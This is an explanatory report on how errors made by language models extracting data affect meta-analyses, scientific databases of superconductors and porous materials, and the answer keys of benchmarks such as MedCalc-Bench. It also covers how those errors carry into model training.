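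The block would move this time, but only someone who knew roughly where it belonged would notice. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that meta-pipe doesn't use two independent extractors, as the PRISMA guideline recommends. It does repeat each analysis, leaving out one trial at a time. In the five-trial example, that would expose the error in the standard deviation, because the fixed-effect result would drop from 3.9 to 1.0 without the fifth trial. It would do little to expose the error in SELECT2, where the wrong risk ratio is almost the same as the right one.

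### How often human errors change the result

The largest study of how extraction errors affect published results examined data extracted by people. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 201 reviews of treatment side effects against their sources. The reviews contained 829 meta-analyses with data from 10,386 trials. The data didn't match the sources for 17.0% of the trials, and 66.8% of the meta-analyses had at least one such trial.

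Of the reviews, 83% reported using two data extractors. Reviews that reported double extraction or a second check had only slightly lower odds of containing errors, and the estimate is too uncertain to show whether either practice helped.

About half of the errors were wrong numbers. One meta-analysis of heart failure recorded 482 cases for a trial that had 68. The 482 were patients who had stopped treatment because of side effects. Another 30% of the errors were entries that Xu and colleagues couldn't trace to any source, often because the outcome was poorly defined. In 12.5%, the trial hadn't reported the outcome and the reviewers had assumed that nobody experienced it. Swapped groups made up only 1.9%.

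Xu and colleagues corrected the data and reran 288 meta-analyses to measure how the errors affected the results. They left out meta-analyses with untraceable entries because the correct values were unknown.

| Change after correction | Meta-analyses (of 288) |
|---|---|
| Effect changed by 20% or more | 37 (12.8%) |
| Effect changed by 50% or more | 13 (4.5%) |
| Direction of the effect changed | 10 (3.5%) |
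| Statistical significance changed | 19 (6.6%) |

All 288 meta-analyses contained errors, so the risk for an average meta-analysis is lower. With the 275 in which Xu and colleagues found no errors included, the direction of the effect changed in 1.8% of meta-analyses and the statistical significance in 3.4%. These figures may be too low for reviews with vaguely defined outcomes, because they exclude the untraceable entries.

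Meta-analyses of side effects are also sensitive to extraction errors, because many side effects are rare. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 people per group, two deaths with treatment and one without. Recording one death instead of two in the treatment group lowers the risk ratio from 2 to 1. An error of one patient would barely change the ratio for an outcome that half the patients experience.

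Earlier studies that Mathes and colleagues reviewed also found that errors often changed the pooled number but seldom the conclusion. In one, all the data-handling errors in a set of Cochrane reviews affected the summary results but not the reviews' conclusions. In another, the pooled risk ratios from different reviews of the same eight trials differed from the reference by at most 0.05. A third, less reassuring study recalculated ten meta-analyses that each had an error in at least one trial, and the pooled standardised difference changed by more than 0.1 in seven of them.

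Applying these rates to language models would be risky, because a model may repeat the same mistake in every trial. In the study by Xu and colleagues, human errors had no strong tendency in either direction. Correcting the data made the effect smaller in 151 meta-analyses and larger in 137.

### An analysis repeated with model-extracted data

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, tested how using models to extract data affects a meta-analysis's conclusion. They repeated a 2015 meta-analysis of intercropping (growing two or more crops together), for which researchers had extracted 746 records by hand from 100 papers. Lu and colleagues could match 90 of these papers to the original data, and had models extract 42 fields from each paper.

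The original analysis tested whether two crops grown together use land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlap less. It measured efficiency with the land equivalent ratio, which divides each crop's yield in the mixture by its yield when grown alone and adds the two results. If the crops yield 60% and 70% of what they would yield alone, the ratio is 1.3, and growing the same amounts separately would take 30% more land. Separation between the seasons is scored from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap).

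One record can therefore depend on four yields and four dates taken from different parts of a paper. A trial may also have several sites, years and fertiliser levels, and the yields have to come from matching plots.

Six open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B, extracted the data in three ways. In the direct method, the model received the whole paper and a single prompt. In the staged workflow, the model marked the relevant passages, then built the records from them. The third method divided the work among a planner and four other agents.

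The score combines the similarity of the extracted values to the reference (*S*), the share of filled fields that should have been filled (*F*), and the share of reported fields that the model filled (*C*). It equals 2*SFC*/(*SF* + *C*). For example, an extraction with *S* = 0.7, *F* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.6 scores 0.58.

The direct method had the best mean score, 0.577, and scored highest with each of the six models. Part of its lead came from failed runs, which were scored as omissions. The table totals the runs for all six models on the 90 papers.

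| Method | Returned records | Returned an empty table | Returned nothing usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 423 | 3 | 114 |
| Staged workflow | 396 | 10 | 134 |
| Several agents | 350 | 116 | 74 |

The agents produced an empty table in 21% of their runs, and this kind of failure is the most likely to go unnoticed. When Lu and colleagues compared only the papers for which all three methods had returned records, the direct method was still best with four of the six models.

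They also inspected the results for eight papers. The agents had extracted eight records from a paper that contained three and 15 from a paper that contained two, but none from two others. The prompt's instruction to prefer "too many distinct records over too few" may have encouraged the extra records.

Lu and colleagues then fitted the original regression to each set of extracted data. With the reference data from the 90 papers, the slope is 0.290 (95% interval 0.166 to 0.413), so the land equivalent ratio rises by 0.29 from full overlap to no overlap. With the direct method, the data extracted by each of the six models gave a positive slope, and five of the slopes were significant.

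The size of the effect was less reliable. The slopes were generally too steep, including all three from Qwen3.6-35B, the only model that gave a significant positive slope with every method. The closest estimate was 0.295, from Qwen3.6-27B with the direct method, but its interval included zero. That model returned records for only 48 of the 90 papers. One combination of model and method gave a slope without a valid interval.

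Random errors in measuring overlap would normally flatten the slope, much as random labelling errors weaken an effect. The steeper slopes therefore suggest that some errors or omissions were related to the results, although chance could also have contributed.

The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers matched the extracted records one to one with the reference records before the regression, which probably removed many of the surplus extracted records. But the models were small or fairly old, and a stronger one might do better. Lu and colleagues conclude that model-extracted data can support exploration but can't replace human-curated data when the size of an effect matters.

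*AutoSynthesis* (2026), which presents a system that automates whole meta-analyses, gives a more favourable assessment. The system's pooled standardised difference was 0.143, compared with 0.020 in the published analysis, and the paper describes the conclusions as broadly similar because the confidence intervals overlap. Both effects are small, but overlap is a weak test of agreement if the two analyses use mostly the same trials. The intervals reflect chance variation in which patients were sampled, which can't explain why two extractions from the same reports differ.

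### When errors cancel out

Each trial's error affects the pooled result in proportion to the trial's weight. If *k* trials have equal weights, and their effects contain independent errors with mean *b* and standard deviation *s*, the pooled effect is off by *b* on average, with a standard deviation of *s*/√*k*. For example, if the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points, pooling 25 trials reduces the standard deviation to 0.4 points. But if every trial's effect is half a point too high, the pooled effect is also half a point too high, however many trials there are.

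Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of an extraction error much when there are few trials or one dominates. If a single trial has half the weight, half of its error goes into the pooled result.

Some errors cancel out before the trials are combined. If a model reads both groups' means two points too high, the difference between them stays correct. In the intercropping study, recording all four yields in the wrong unit wouldn't change the land equivalent ratio.

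Other errors consistently push the result one way. Recording a standard error as a standard deviation always exaggerates a standardised difference. Swapping the groups reverses the effect, so if this happens at random in 5% of equally weighted trials, the pooled effect shrinks by 10% on average. If a model usually extracts the last time point in a report and the benefit fades with time, each such error makes the treatment look less effective. In the knee trial, the benefit would appear to be 4.3 points instead of 7.4.

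A meta-analysis can also miss a harm if the extractor assumes that nobody had a side effect because the report doesn't mention it. Xu and colleagues expect this error to pull the pooled effect towards zero if the groups are of similar size. Whether it does depends on the analysis, because the usual methods for risk ratios leave out trials with no events in either group. An analysis of risk differences can include these trials, each with a difference of zero.

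A random-effects model doesn't remove errors that mostly push results in one direction. Deeks and colleagues explain that the model estimates the average effect correctly only if the biases in the trials are symmetrical, which they consider unlikely. They are writing about flaws in the trials themselves, but the arithmetic is the same for extraction errors. Random errors do widen the confidence interval, because they make the trials' results vary more.

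The condition is stricter for a regression like the one on intercropping. According to *Benchmark Illusion*, errors in the outcome have to average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables. As with labelled texts, an average error of zero overall isn't enough.

### Missing results

If a model misses results at random, the pooled effect is less precise but right on average. In the five-trial example, leaving out one of the trials with a difference of 1 raises the pooled difference to 1.75, and leaving out the fifth lowers it to 1.0. The average over the five possible omissions is 1.6, the correct value.

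A single omission can still change the conclusion. Without the fifth trial, the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4, so the effect is no longer significant. Similarly, in the intercropping data, the original study reported a slope of about 0.21 for all 100 papers, compared with 0.29 for the 90 that Lu and colleagues could match.

Omissions cause bias when they depend on the result. This could easily happen, because reports often give less detail about results that aren't significant. Cochrane explains how to calculate a missing standard deviation from an exact *p* value, but the method doesn't work if the report only describes the result as "not significant", so significant results are easier to extract. Lin and Yeh also warn that meta-pipe can't reliably read figures, supplements or complicated multi-page tables. If authors tend to put their less striking results there, meta-pipe will miss more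 of those results.

Suppose many trials of the size used above have tested a treatment that has no effect. A model extracts every result that happens to favour the treatment but misses 30% of the others. Its recall is 85%, close to the 86.5% for people working alone in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. The pooled difference will average 0.2 points instead of zero.

With 20 trials, the pooled result has a standard error of about 0.34, which is larger than this bias. With 200 trials, the standard error falls to 0.11 but the bias is still 0.2, so the analysis would show a significant benefit almost half the time, even if every number in the table were correct.

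A large gap in the extracted data is easy to notice. For one outcome in the stroke review, Codex CLI delivered results from only one of six trials, too few to pool. If it had delivered five of the six, the analysis would have run normally. A forest plot shows only the trials in the table, so a reviewer has to compare it with the list of included trials to find the missing ones, then reread their reports. None of the extraction tests described here checked whether the results that models miss differ from those they find.

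## Scientific databases built by language models

Language models also extract data for permanent databases, which people use for purposes their makers didn't plan for. To build one, researchers collect thousands of papers on a subject and have a model record every value of certain properties. Software filters the values and merges records that describe the same thing. The researchers then publish the table for anyone to search or download.

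Errors in these databases last longer than errors in a single review. A reviewer has the trial reports at hand, but a database user usually sees a name and a number without the source paper. Users copy values into their own analyses, and later corrections to the database don't reach those copies. Researchers also train models on the data, for example to predict a property from a chemical formula. A wrong value can then affect predictions for similar materials, and nobody looking at a prediction can tell which value caused it.

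### From 26,210 papers to 3,137 records

*Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) describes a database of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The main value in each record is this transition temperature, in kelvin (K). Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 K, and room temperature is about 298 K.

Software converted 26,210 papers to text, and the language model MiniMax-M3.1-Flash extracted data from nearly all of them. For each paper, the model received one prompt for the materials and up to seven more for groups of properties, such as crystal structure or behaviour under pressure.

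The model proposed 19,576 records, but 8,076 of them named a substance that isn't a superconductor. Lu calls this the typical mistake of a model reading a reference list. Of the other 11,500 records, 7,090 became new rows, and the software merged the rest into existing rows or dropped them. Further merging left 3,137 records on 1,371 materials. Many of the lost records were duplicates, so the drop from 19,576 to 3,137 doesn't show how many were wrong.

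Five checks determine which values are kept. The first requires a quotation that appears in the paper. The software ignores differences in typography, but "39 K" doesn't match "39.5 K". This check accounts for 644,438 of the 659,252 rejected values, but these can't all be fabrications, because the 19,576 proposed records, with ten properties each, have room for fewer than 200,000 values. Lu explains that most papers don't report most of the properties, so many of the rejections are probably fields where the model had nothing to enter.

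The second check requires the text around the value to name the material, and it rejected 13,121 transition temperatures. In one case, a paragraph gave the transition temperatures of two compounds, and the model recorded magnesium diboride's, 39 K, as that of a copper oxide.

A name isn't always enough to tell two materials apart. Ordinary (bulk) iron selenide, FeSe, becomes superconducting near 8 K, but one paper also reported 109 K for a single layer of FeSe on another crystal. The model recorded 109 K for bulk FeSe. Lu says the second check stops this error, but the quoted sentence contains both "FeSe" and "109 K". The record still ranks first among iron-based superconductors in a ranking Lu made from the finished database.

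The third check rejects temperatures above 200 K as implausible, except for hydrides (compounds of hydrogen), and applies a stricter limit to pure elements. It wouldn't reject 109 K for FeSe.

The fourth check separates measurements from calculations. Papers often give predicted and measured temperatures in the same paragraph, and earlier versions of the database listed two hydrides with temperatures of 288 K and 276 K that came from theoretical studies. The software now rejects a value if the wording near it indicates a prediction. If the wording is unclear, the record keeps the model's own classification as a flag, "measured" or "calculated".

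The fifth check compares values across papers. The software merges values for the same material that are within 1 K of each other, and if no group of values dominates, it keeps the best-documented record. If a material has both a measured and a calculated temperature, it keeps only the measured one. The check doesn't help when only one paper covers a material.

### An audit of 500 surviving records

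To estimate how many errors remain, Lu sampled 500 records in proportion to the database's mix of material families and temperature ranges. Lu then gave two models from DeepSeek each record with the full converted text of its paper.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The value is in the text | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| The text is about the right material | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Both | 93.4% | 91.8% |

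The 93.4% rate has a 95% interval of 90.9% to 95.3%. If the rate holds for the whole database, about 200 of its 3,137 records fail at least one of the two conditions.

Lu read the 33 records that the first model didn't accept. One listed 6.5 K as the transition temperature of FeSe, although according to the source sentence the films were not superconducting down to 6.5 K. Another listed 0.8 K as a transition temperature when it was an increase in temperature. The database stores the source sentence with each value, so users can catch such errors by reading it, but someone who downloads the whole table to train a model probably won't catch them.

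The audit also tested the flag for calculated values. The first model found 38 calculated temperatures in the sample, and the database had stored 15 of them as measured. It had stored no measured temperatures as calculated. In two of the 15 cases, the sentence contained wording for both measurement and calculation, and the software's rule favours measurement.

Lu's best estimate of the share of calculated values in the database is 7.6%, the share found in the sample. That is probably a little low, because flagged records make up a smaller share of the sample (about 5%) than of the database (5.9%). Adding the expected number of missed cases to the 185 flagged records gives an estimate of nearly 9%.

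Neither DeepSeek model took part in the extraction, which makes the audit stronger than having a model check its own work. But the two models are from the same family and may miss the same errors. Both accepted 453 records, both rejected 27, and they disagreed on 20. Lu describes reading the rejected records and the calculated values by hand, but not a sample of the accepted records, so a record with an error that both models missed is counted as correct. The first model accepted a record of FeSe at 70 K, which may come from the same confusion between a thin layer and the bulk material.

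The models also read the converted text rather than the printed page, so they couldn't detect a digit that the conversion had changed. The audit covers only records that passed the checks, so it doesn't estimate how many correct values the checks rejected or the extraction missed.

### Why errors gather among the highest values

Someone looking for a better superconductor will sort the table by temperature and start at the top. The share of records flagged as calculated rises steeply in that direction:

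| Transition temperature | Flagged as calculated |
|---|---|
| All records | 5.9% |
| 25 K or more | 9% |
| 50 K or more | 13% |
| 100 K or more | 21% |
| 150 K or more | 28% |
| 250 K or more | 41% |

A value correctly flagged as calculated isn't an error, because it accurately records a prediction. It is an error if the flag is wrong. The audit also found that the calculated values were mostly at high temperatures and among hydrides. The two highest records are both hydrides at 298 K. One comes from a paper that reports a measurement of zero resistance. The other comes from a paper about predicted structures, and its stored "sentence" is only the label of a structure.

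Outright errors also appear among the database's highest values. The highest temperature listed for a copper oxide is 175 K, which is above any measured value for these materials. It comes from a theoretical paper in which a value of 0.15 "corresponds to about 175 K", and it passed the plausibility check because it is below 200 K.

Errors are concentrated among the highest values because high values are rare among correct records. Suppose a database has 10,000 values, of which 2% are wrong. If one in 1,000 correct values and one in 20 wrong values lie above some threshold, there will be about ten correct values and ten wrong ones above it. A user who looks only at those values will find that about half are wrong, even though 98% of the database is correct.

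*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation with 400 invented materials and about 1,300 reported values. Errors made up 39% of the 20 largest values when 5% of all values were wrong, and 89% when 15% were wrong. These figures depend on the kinds of error in the simulation, some of which changed a value by a factor of ten or a thousand. Errors would be less concentrated among the largest values in a database with tight limits on plausible values.

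### Finding doubtful values

Manoj and colleagues also have a real database of coefficients that describe how strongly a crystal's optical properties respond to a voltage. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, extracted 816 candidate values from 43 papers, and 414 passed the pipeline's checks. The researchers had a hand-made reference for three of the papers, and 30 of the 112 accepted values from those papers were defective. Eleven had the right number under the wrong label, and four were ten times too small because of a unit error. The three papers were dense and one was a scan, so an ordinary paper would probably yield fewer errors.

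Further checks that needed no reference data caught 21 of the 30. Most used physics. A crystal's symmetry forces some coefficients to be zero, so any nonzero value for them is a mistake. Other quantities must satisfy an equation. In one paper, two extracted values implied that a third had to be 103, but the extracted value was 10.73, which suggested that it was too small by a factor of ten.

If several papers report the same quantity, software can also look for outliers. The method takes the logarithm *y* of each value and calculates

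*z* = 0.6745 × (*y* − median) / MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of the logarithms from their median, with a minimum so that near-identical reports don't make every small difference look suspicious. It flags a value if *z* is above 3.5 or below −3.5. If five papers report 20, 21, 22, 23 and 210, the last has a *z* of about 22 with the minimum used in the simulation. It is also almost exactly ten times the median, which points to a lost decimal point.

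Over half the simulated materials had only one report, so comparing papers could not reveal errors in their records. For these materials, a model trained on the other records can predict the value, and software can flag the reported value if it is far from the prediction. But the correct value for an exceptional material may also be far from its prediction. When the researchers applied this method to 232 accepted records in the real database, it flagged 20, and about half of those records were legitimate.

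When 15% of the simulated values were wrong, the checks together found 81% of the errors, and 85% of the values they flagged were wrong. They did worst on values taken from another, often similar, material (the same kind of error as FeSe's 109 K), finding only 55% of them.

### Delete, down-weight or keep

The paper's title suggests deleting anything doubtful. To test this, Manoj and colleagues trained prediction models on the simulated data in several ways, then measured their average error on materials the models hadn't seen. The errors below are in powers of ten, so 0.30 would mean a typical prediction is off by a factor of two. In all rows but the first, 15% of the data were wrong before any cleaning.

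| Training data | Average error |
|---|---|
| Correct values only | 0.132 |
| All values, equal weight | 0.175 |
| One median value per material | 0.171 |
| All values, with a training method less sensitive to outliers | 0.153 |
| All values, with doubtful ones given less weight | 0.140 |
| Doubtful values deleted | 0.136 |

Deleting doubtful values is clearly better than keeping them at full weight, but hardly better than keeping them at reduced weight. In both tests, the software first repaired values that were off by a power of ten, so some of the improvement comes from repair rather than deletion or weighting.

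Deletion also does harm when the data are good. When the data contained no errors, the model-based check flagged 4.5% of the records, and deleting them raised the average error from 0.132 to 0.139. When 5% of the values were wrong, only 55% of the flagged values were errors. Deletion may also remove the values that someone looking for exceptional materials wants. The researchers therefore recommend giving doubtful values less weight, rather than deleting them, when exceptional ones are likely. They also keep every held or rejected value with a reason, so that someone can reverse the decision.

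The simulation was an easy test for the checks, because the features of each invented material largely determined its value. But the real database also gives some support for them. Without the step that compares papers, nearly every record had the same weight in training, and the model's predictions beat a simple baseline by 37%, compared with 46% when the step was included.

Deleting or weighting records does not help when the extraction omits the conditions of a measurement. Depending on the conditions compared, between 39% and 72% of the 232 records match another record in every compared field but have a different value. Both values may be right, for example because the researchers measured two films under different strain. Without that information, a model gets the same input with two different answers.

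### Corrections that introduce errors

*ORCHID* (Arróyave, Saal and Shin, 2026) presents a database of 73,542 values from 1,321 papers, mostly on mixtures of two elements. It covers which phases (liquids or particular crystals) are stable at which temperatures, and the energies involved. Two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, read each table independently, and the pipeline accepts a row if the two readings agree and the row passes further checks.

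This arrangement failed when Gemini, given one version of the prompt, returned a single empty row for some tables that Claude read completely. The software counted rows instead of values, so it treated the empty row as a vote. The problem affected 98 tables in 79 papers, and the researchers found it only when they tested the models on synthetic papers with known contents.

Before release, Arróyave and colleagues had language-model agents search for errors in random samples and check each suspected error against the printed page. They corrected what the agents found, drew new samples, and repeated the process. The table shows the share of records with a wrong value or state (the phases and conditions a value refers to):

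| Subject of the audit | First audit | After the first corrections | After further corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements and compositions | 3.6% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Phases | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Units and conditions | 10.9% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Pairing of measured and calculated energies | 3.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Each sample had 110 records, except those for phases, which had 300. In a sample of 110, a change from 1.8% to 2.7% is a difference of one record. Only the improvement for phases is clear, though the one for units and conditions is likely.

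Some of the errors in the second audit came from corrections. One rule was meant to move records to the set of elements they concerned, but it relied on compositions that were already wrong, so it filed about 290 compounds under too few elements, in some cases only one. Another rule changed temperatures printed as 0 K to room temperature, including in some theoretical calculations, where 0 K can be correct.

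After the next round of corrections, the researchers sampled 155 of the changed records and found 12 new errors. Eleven were among 25 records of reactions that occur at a fixed temperature. The software had worked out the type of each reaction and overwritten the type printed in the paper. The team fixed these errors before release. A random sample of the whole database isn't enough to catch such problems, because a 44% error rate in one small group of changed records can disappear in an average over 73,542 values.

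A correction can also bias the data. An early rule converted the units of a measured energy if this brought the value closer to a theoretical calculation. The researchers withdrew the rule because they use the same measurements to estimate how accurate such calculations are, and the rule would have made the calculations look better than they were.

The error rates share a weakness with Lu's because language models did most of the checking. The researchers planned a human review of 300 values, but it remained incomplete and gives no overall accuracy figure. A human expert named the phases in 48 regions of phase diagrams without seeing the model's answers and agreed with the model on 45. That test did not cover the numerical values that make up most of the database.

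### Repairing existing databases

Language models can also find database errors that predate them. *LitMOF* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) applies language models to metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal atoms linked by organic molecules. Researchers screen thousands of these structures by computer for uses such as capturing carbon dioxide. An earlier study by White and colleagues found that 51% of the entries in 14 databases, more than 1.9 million structures, break basic rules about how atoms bond.

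Older software could detect many invalid structures but not repair them, because the information needed for a repair is often in the original paper. LitMOF has one agent read the database entry and another read the paper. A third works out which atoms and molecules the structure should contain, and a fourth compares this with the stored file and edits the file if they differ.

In one example, the formula in the paper has three linking molecules and one solvent molecule for every two atoms of the metal dysprosium. The stored file has eight dysprosium atoms, so it should contain 12 linking molecules and four solvent molecules, but it contains 16 and eight. The extras are the same molecules in alternative positions, which the file lists as if all were present at once. LitMOF separates the possible arrangements, calculates the energy of each and keeps the one with the lowest energy. Other repairs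 add missing hydrogen atoms or correct bonds.

Kim and colleagues report that LitMOF repaired 9,277 invalid entries, or 69.1% of the unusable structures that one widely used database had taken from the main crystal archive. It also found 8,771 frameworks that papers describe but whose structures nobody had deposited in the archive, so checking the existing entries could not have revealed that they were missing.

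The repairs affect which materials look promising. A material for capturing carbon dioxide directly from air should bind carbon dioxide in preference to water. Kim and colleagues found that structural errors severely distorted both the calculated binding energies and the calculated preference for carbon dioxide, so the ranking included false candidates and left out good ones.

However, the errors in these databases don't seem to concentrate among the top-ranked entries as strongly as in the simulated data. White and colleagues found that 52% of the top candidates in recent screening studies were invalid, almost the same as the 51% of all entries. The two figures cover different sets of structures, but one would expect little concentration if a faulty structure is about as likely to make a material look worse as better. By contrast, a lost decimal point or a prediction stored as a measurement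 can put a value far above all the correct ones.

Unlike the other pipelines, LitMOF can test a repair against chemistry as well as the text. A correct structure must have the right proportions of atoms and a plausible energy. But the model reads the expected proportions from the paper. If it misreads the formula, the repaired structure may match that misreading, and the comparison will show no error unless the archive also has a valid chemical diagram.

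## Benchmarks and training data with extracted answers

A wrong value in a materials database misleads the people who look it up and can introduce errors into models trained on it. An error in a benchmark's answer key can change the score of every model evaluated on the benchmark.

Writing thousands of reference answers by hand is expensive, so researchers may use a language model to extract the facts from each document and a script to calculate the answer from them. If the language model extracts a wrong fact, a tested model loses credit for answering correctly and gains credit for making the same mistake.

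Wrong reference answers can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 reference answers are wrong. Model A answers 95 questions correctly, including those 20, but scores 75 because the 20 are marked wrong. Model B answers only 90 correctly, but its ten mistakes match ten of the wrong reference answers, so it scores 90.

Developers can use the same comparison to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times and software rewards the answers that match the reference. Training then makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely.

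### How MedCalc-Bench got its answers

MedCalc-Bench, published in 2024, tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patients' notes. It has 11,100 cases, 1,047 of them for testing, and covers 55 calculators, such as formulas for kidney function or stroke risk. The notes come from published case reports. GPT-3.5 matched the notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values each calculator needs, and Python scripts written by the researchers computed the reference answers. The researchers also reviewed the test cases by hand. A model's answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer.

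Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found errors from all three steps. One question asks for a patient's anion gap, a measure of acid build-up in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The notes don't give an albumin level, and GPT-4 recorded the patient's haemoglobin level, 17.1 g/dL, as albumin. The uncorrected gap is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, or 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. The correction adds 2.5 for every g/dL by which albumin is below 4, so the script calculated 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75.

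Nobody can calculate the score from these notes, but a model that correctly said so would get no credit. Searching the notes for 17.1 would have seemed to confirm the value, but a range rule would have caught the error, because an albumin level of 17.1 is physiologically impossible.

The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one value twice because of a human error. A third kind of error came from the matching, which gave one patient with dangerously low blood sugar a question about correcting sodium for high blood sugar. Ye and colleagues don't report how many errors came from each step, so the share due to GPT-4's extraction is unknown.

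### The three-phase audit

In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each of the 1,047 test answers using the patient's notes, the values GPT-4 had extracted and a description of the calculation. It could also search the web for the scoring rules. The researchers ran it five times per case and flagged the 279 answers (26.6%) that at least four runs judged wrong. A physician then read seven of the flagged cases along with Gemini's criticism and agreed with the criticism in all seven.

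The second phase used the same model but hid the original answers. Gemini calculated each score from the notes alone, again five times per case, with web search and a tool for running code. It could also answer "unknown". The researchers accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another was very close. Of the 887 new answers this produced, 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 were "unknown". These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set, so the paper concludes that at least 27% of the original answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

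In the third phase, three physicians calculated the scores for 50 cases on which the original and new answers differed greatly. One physician worked on each case, usually without seeing either answer.

| | Original answers | Recomputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the physician | 10 of 50 (20%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| 95% interval | 11% to 33% | 60% to 84% |

These percentages describe disputed cases, so the 20% accuracy figure doesn't apply to the original answers as a whole. The recomputed answers aren't a reliable answer key either, since physicians disagreed with about a quarter of them.

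The physicians' results also suggest that "at least 27%" is too strong. The physicians agreed with the original answer in a fifth of the disputed cases. If that holds for all 286, about 229 original answers are wrong, or 22% of the test set. Part of the difference comes from a looser standard in the third phase, which accepted whole-number scores that were off by one. The 160 cases in which Gemini's runs disagreed may contain more errors, and Gemini and the original pipeline may both have gotten some other answers wrong. The similar results of the first two phases (26.6% and 27.3%) add little support for the 27% estimate, because the same model produced both.

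Some questions have no single right answer. Many notes cover weeks or months of treatment, but the question doesn't specify which day to score. Answers can also change when guidelines do. Doctors compare opioids by converting doses to the equivalent amount of morphine. For 70 mg of methadone a day, the conversion factor in an older US guideline is 12, which gives 840 mg, while the current factor is 4.7, which gives 329 mg.

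### What the wrong answers did to scores

Ye and colleagues tested four leading models from February 2026 on the 887 cases with new answers. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original key, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new key, which used the physicians' answers where available.

Some of that gain may not reflect real ability. Gemini produced most of the new key, and the models tested may share some of its mistakes. The 887 cases also exclude the ones Gemini answered least consistently. But the original key clearly understated what the models could do. It had no "unknown" answers, so a model that correctly answered "unknown" in the 66 cases where the new key has that answer would lose more than seven points on those cases alone.

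The original answers remained in use after their authors began to replace them. In January 2026, Anthropic reported MedCalc-Bench scores of 47.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without saying which version of the benchmark it used. Ye and colleagues ran the same models on both versions. Haiku scored 50.7% on the original and 65.3% on version 1.2, while Sonnet scored 62.6% and 80.5%, so Anthropic probably used the original.

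Versions 1.1 and 1.2 of the benchmark came out in November 2025, and work on a "Verified" version began in December. According to the release notes, the updates fixed errors in the calculators and replaced some notes that didn't suit the question. The release notes don't explain how the new answers were produced or checked, and Ye and colleagues didn't audit those answers. About 70% of the test cases and annotations changed between the original and version 1.2, so the 15 to 18 points that the Claude models gained come partly from different questions, which may be easier.

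### Wrong answers as training rewards

To find out whether a faulty answer key also harms training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 4,593 cases. One copy was rewarded for matching the original answers and the other for matching Gemini's recomputed ones. Everything else was the same, including the order of the cases.

The model answered each question eight times. An answer earned 0.1 for a readable format and another 0.9 if it matched the key. The training method, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each answer's reward and makes answers with a positive result more likely.

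Suppose the albumin question had been in the training set. If the model answered "unknown" seven times and −2.75 once, the seven correct answers would earn 0.1 each and the wrong one 1.0. Relative to the average of about 0.21, the wrong answer would score +0.79 and each correct one −0.11, so training would push the model towards reading haemoglobin as albumin. If all eight answers were "unknown", they would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the question. A wrong key therefore does the most damage where the model already tends to make the same mistake.

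| Test | Before training | Trained on original answers | Trained on recomputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases answered by physicians | 28% | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases with recomputed answers | – | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The difference on the physicians' cases is 13.5 points. These cases are the better test, because the answers in the larger test came from the same process as the second copy's training answers, which gives that copy an advantage. Training on the original answers also helped. The first copy improved by about ten points on the physicians' cases, even though they were chosen because the original answers were in dispute.

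The paper gives a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points for the difference. The interval seems to measure how much the scores varied between checkpoints late in training, and it is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from testing on only 50 cases. Each copy had only one main training run, although the recomputed answers were better in all nine combinations of training settings that the researchers tried. Some of the gain may come from learning when to answer "unknown", which the original key never rewarded. The 50 cases could contain many questions with that answer, because the researchers ranked "unknown" answers among the largest disagreements.

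### Errors that pass from one benchmark to another

Benchmark makers often reuse questions and answers from older benchmarks, including any mistakes. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answers in seven benchmarks by comparing the responses of 114 models to 20,986 questions. Three of the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, mostly on mathematics and science. In the other four, the model has to pick the best of two or more responses to a prompt.

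Stronger models should choose the reference answer more often than weaker ones. If 60% of the weakest models choose it and only 5% of the strongest do, the reference may be wrong. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, puts this into a formula. The probability that a model chooses the reference answer is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model chooses the reference answer with probability *c* and a very strong one with probability *d*.

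Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from questions that behaved normally. They then fitted the curve to each question twice, with *d* = 1 and with *d* = 0, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. They flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those they could analyse. They had to leave out questions on which all the models gave the same answer, including 27 where every model that writes answers disagreed with the reference.

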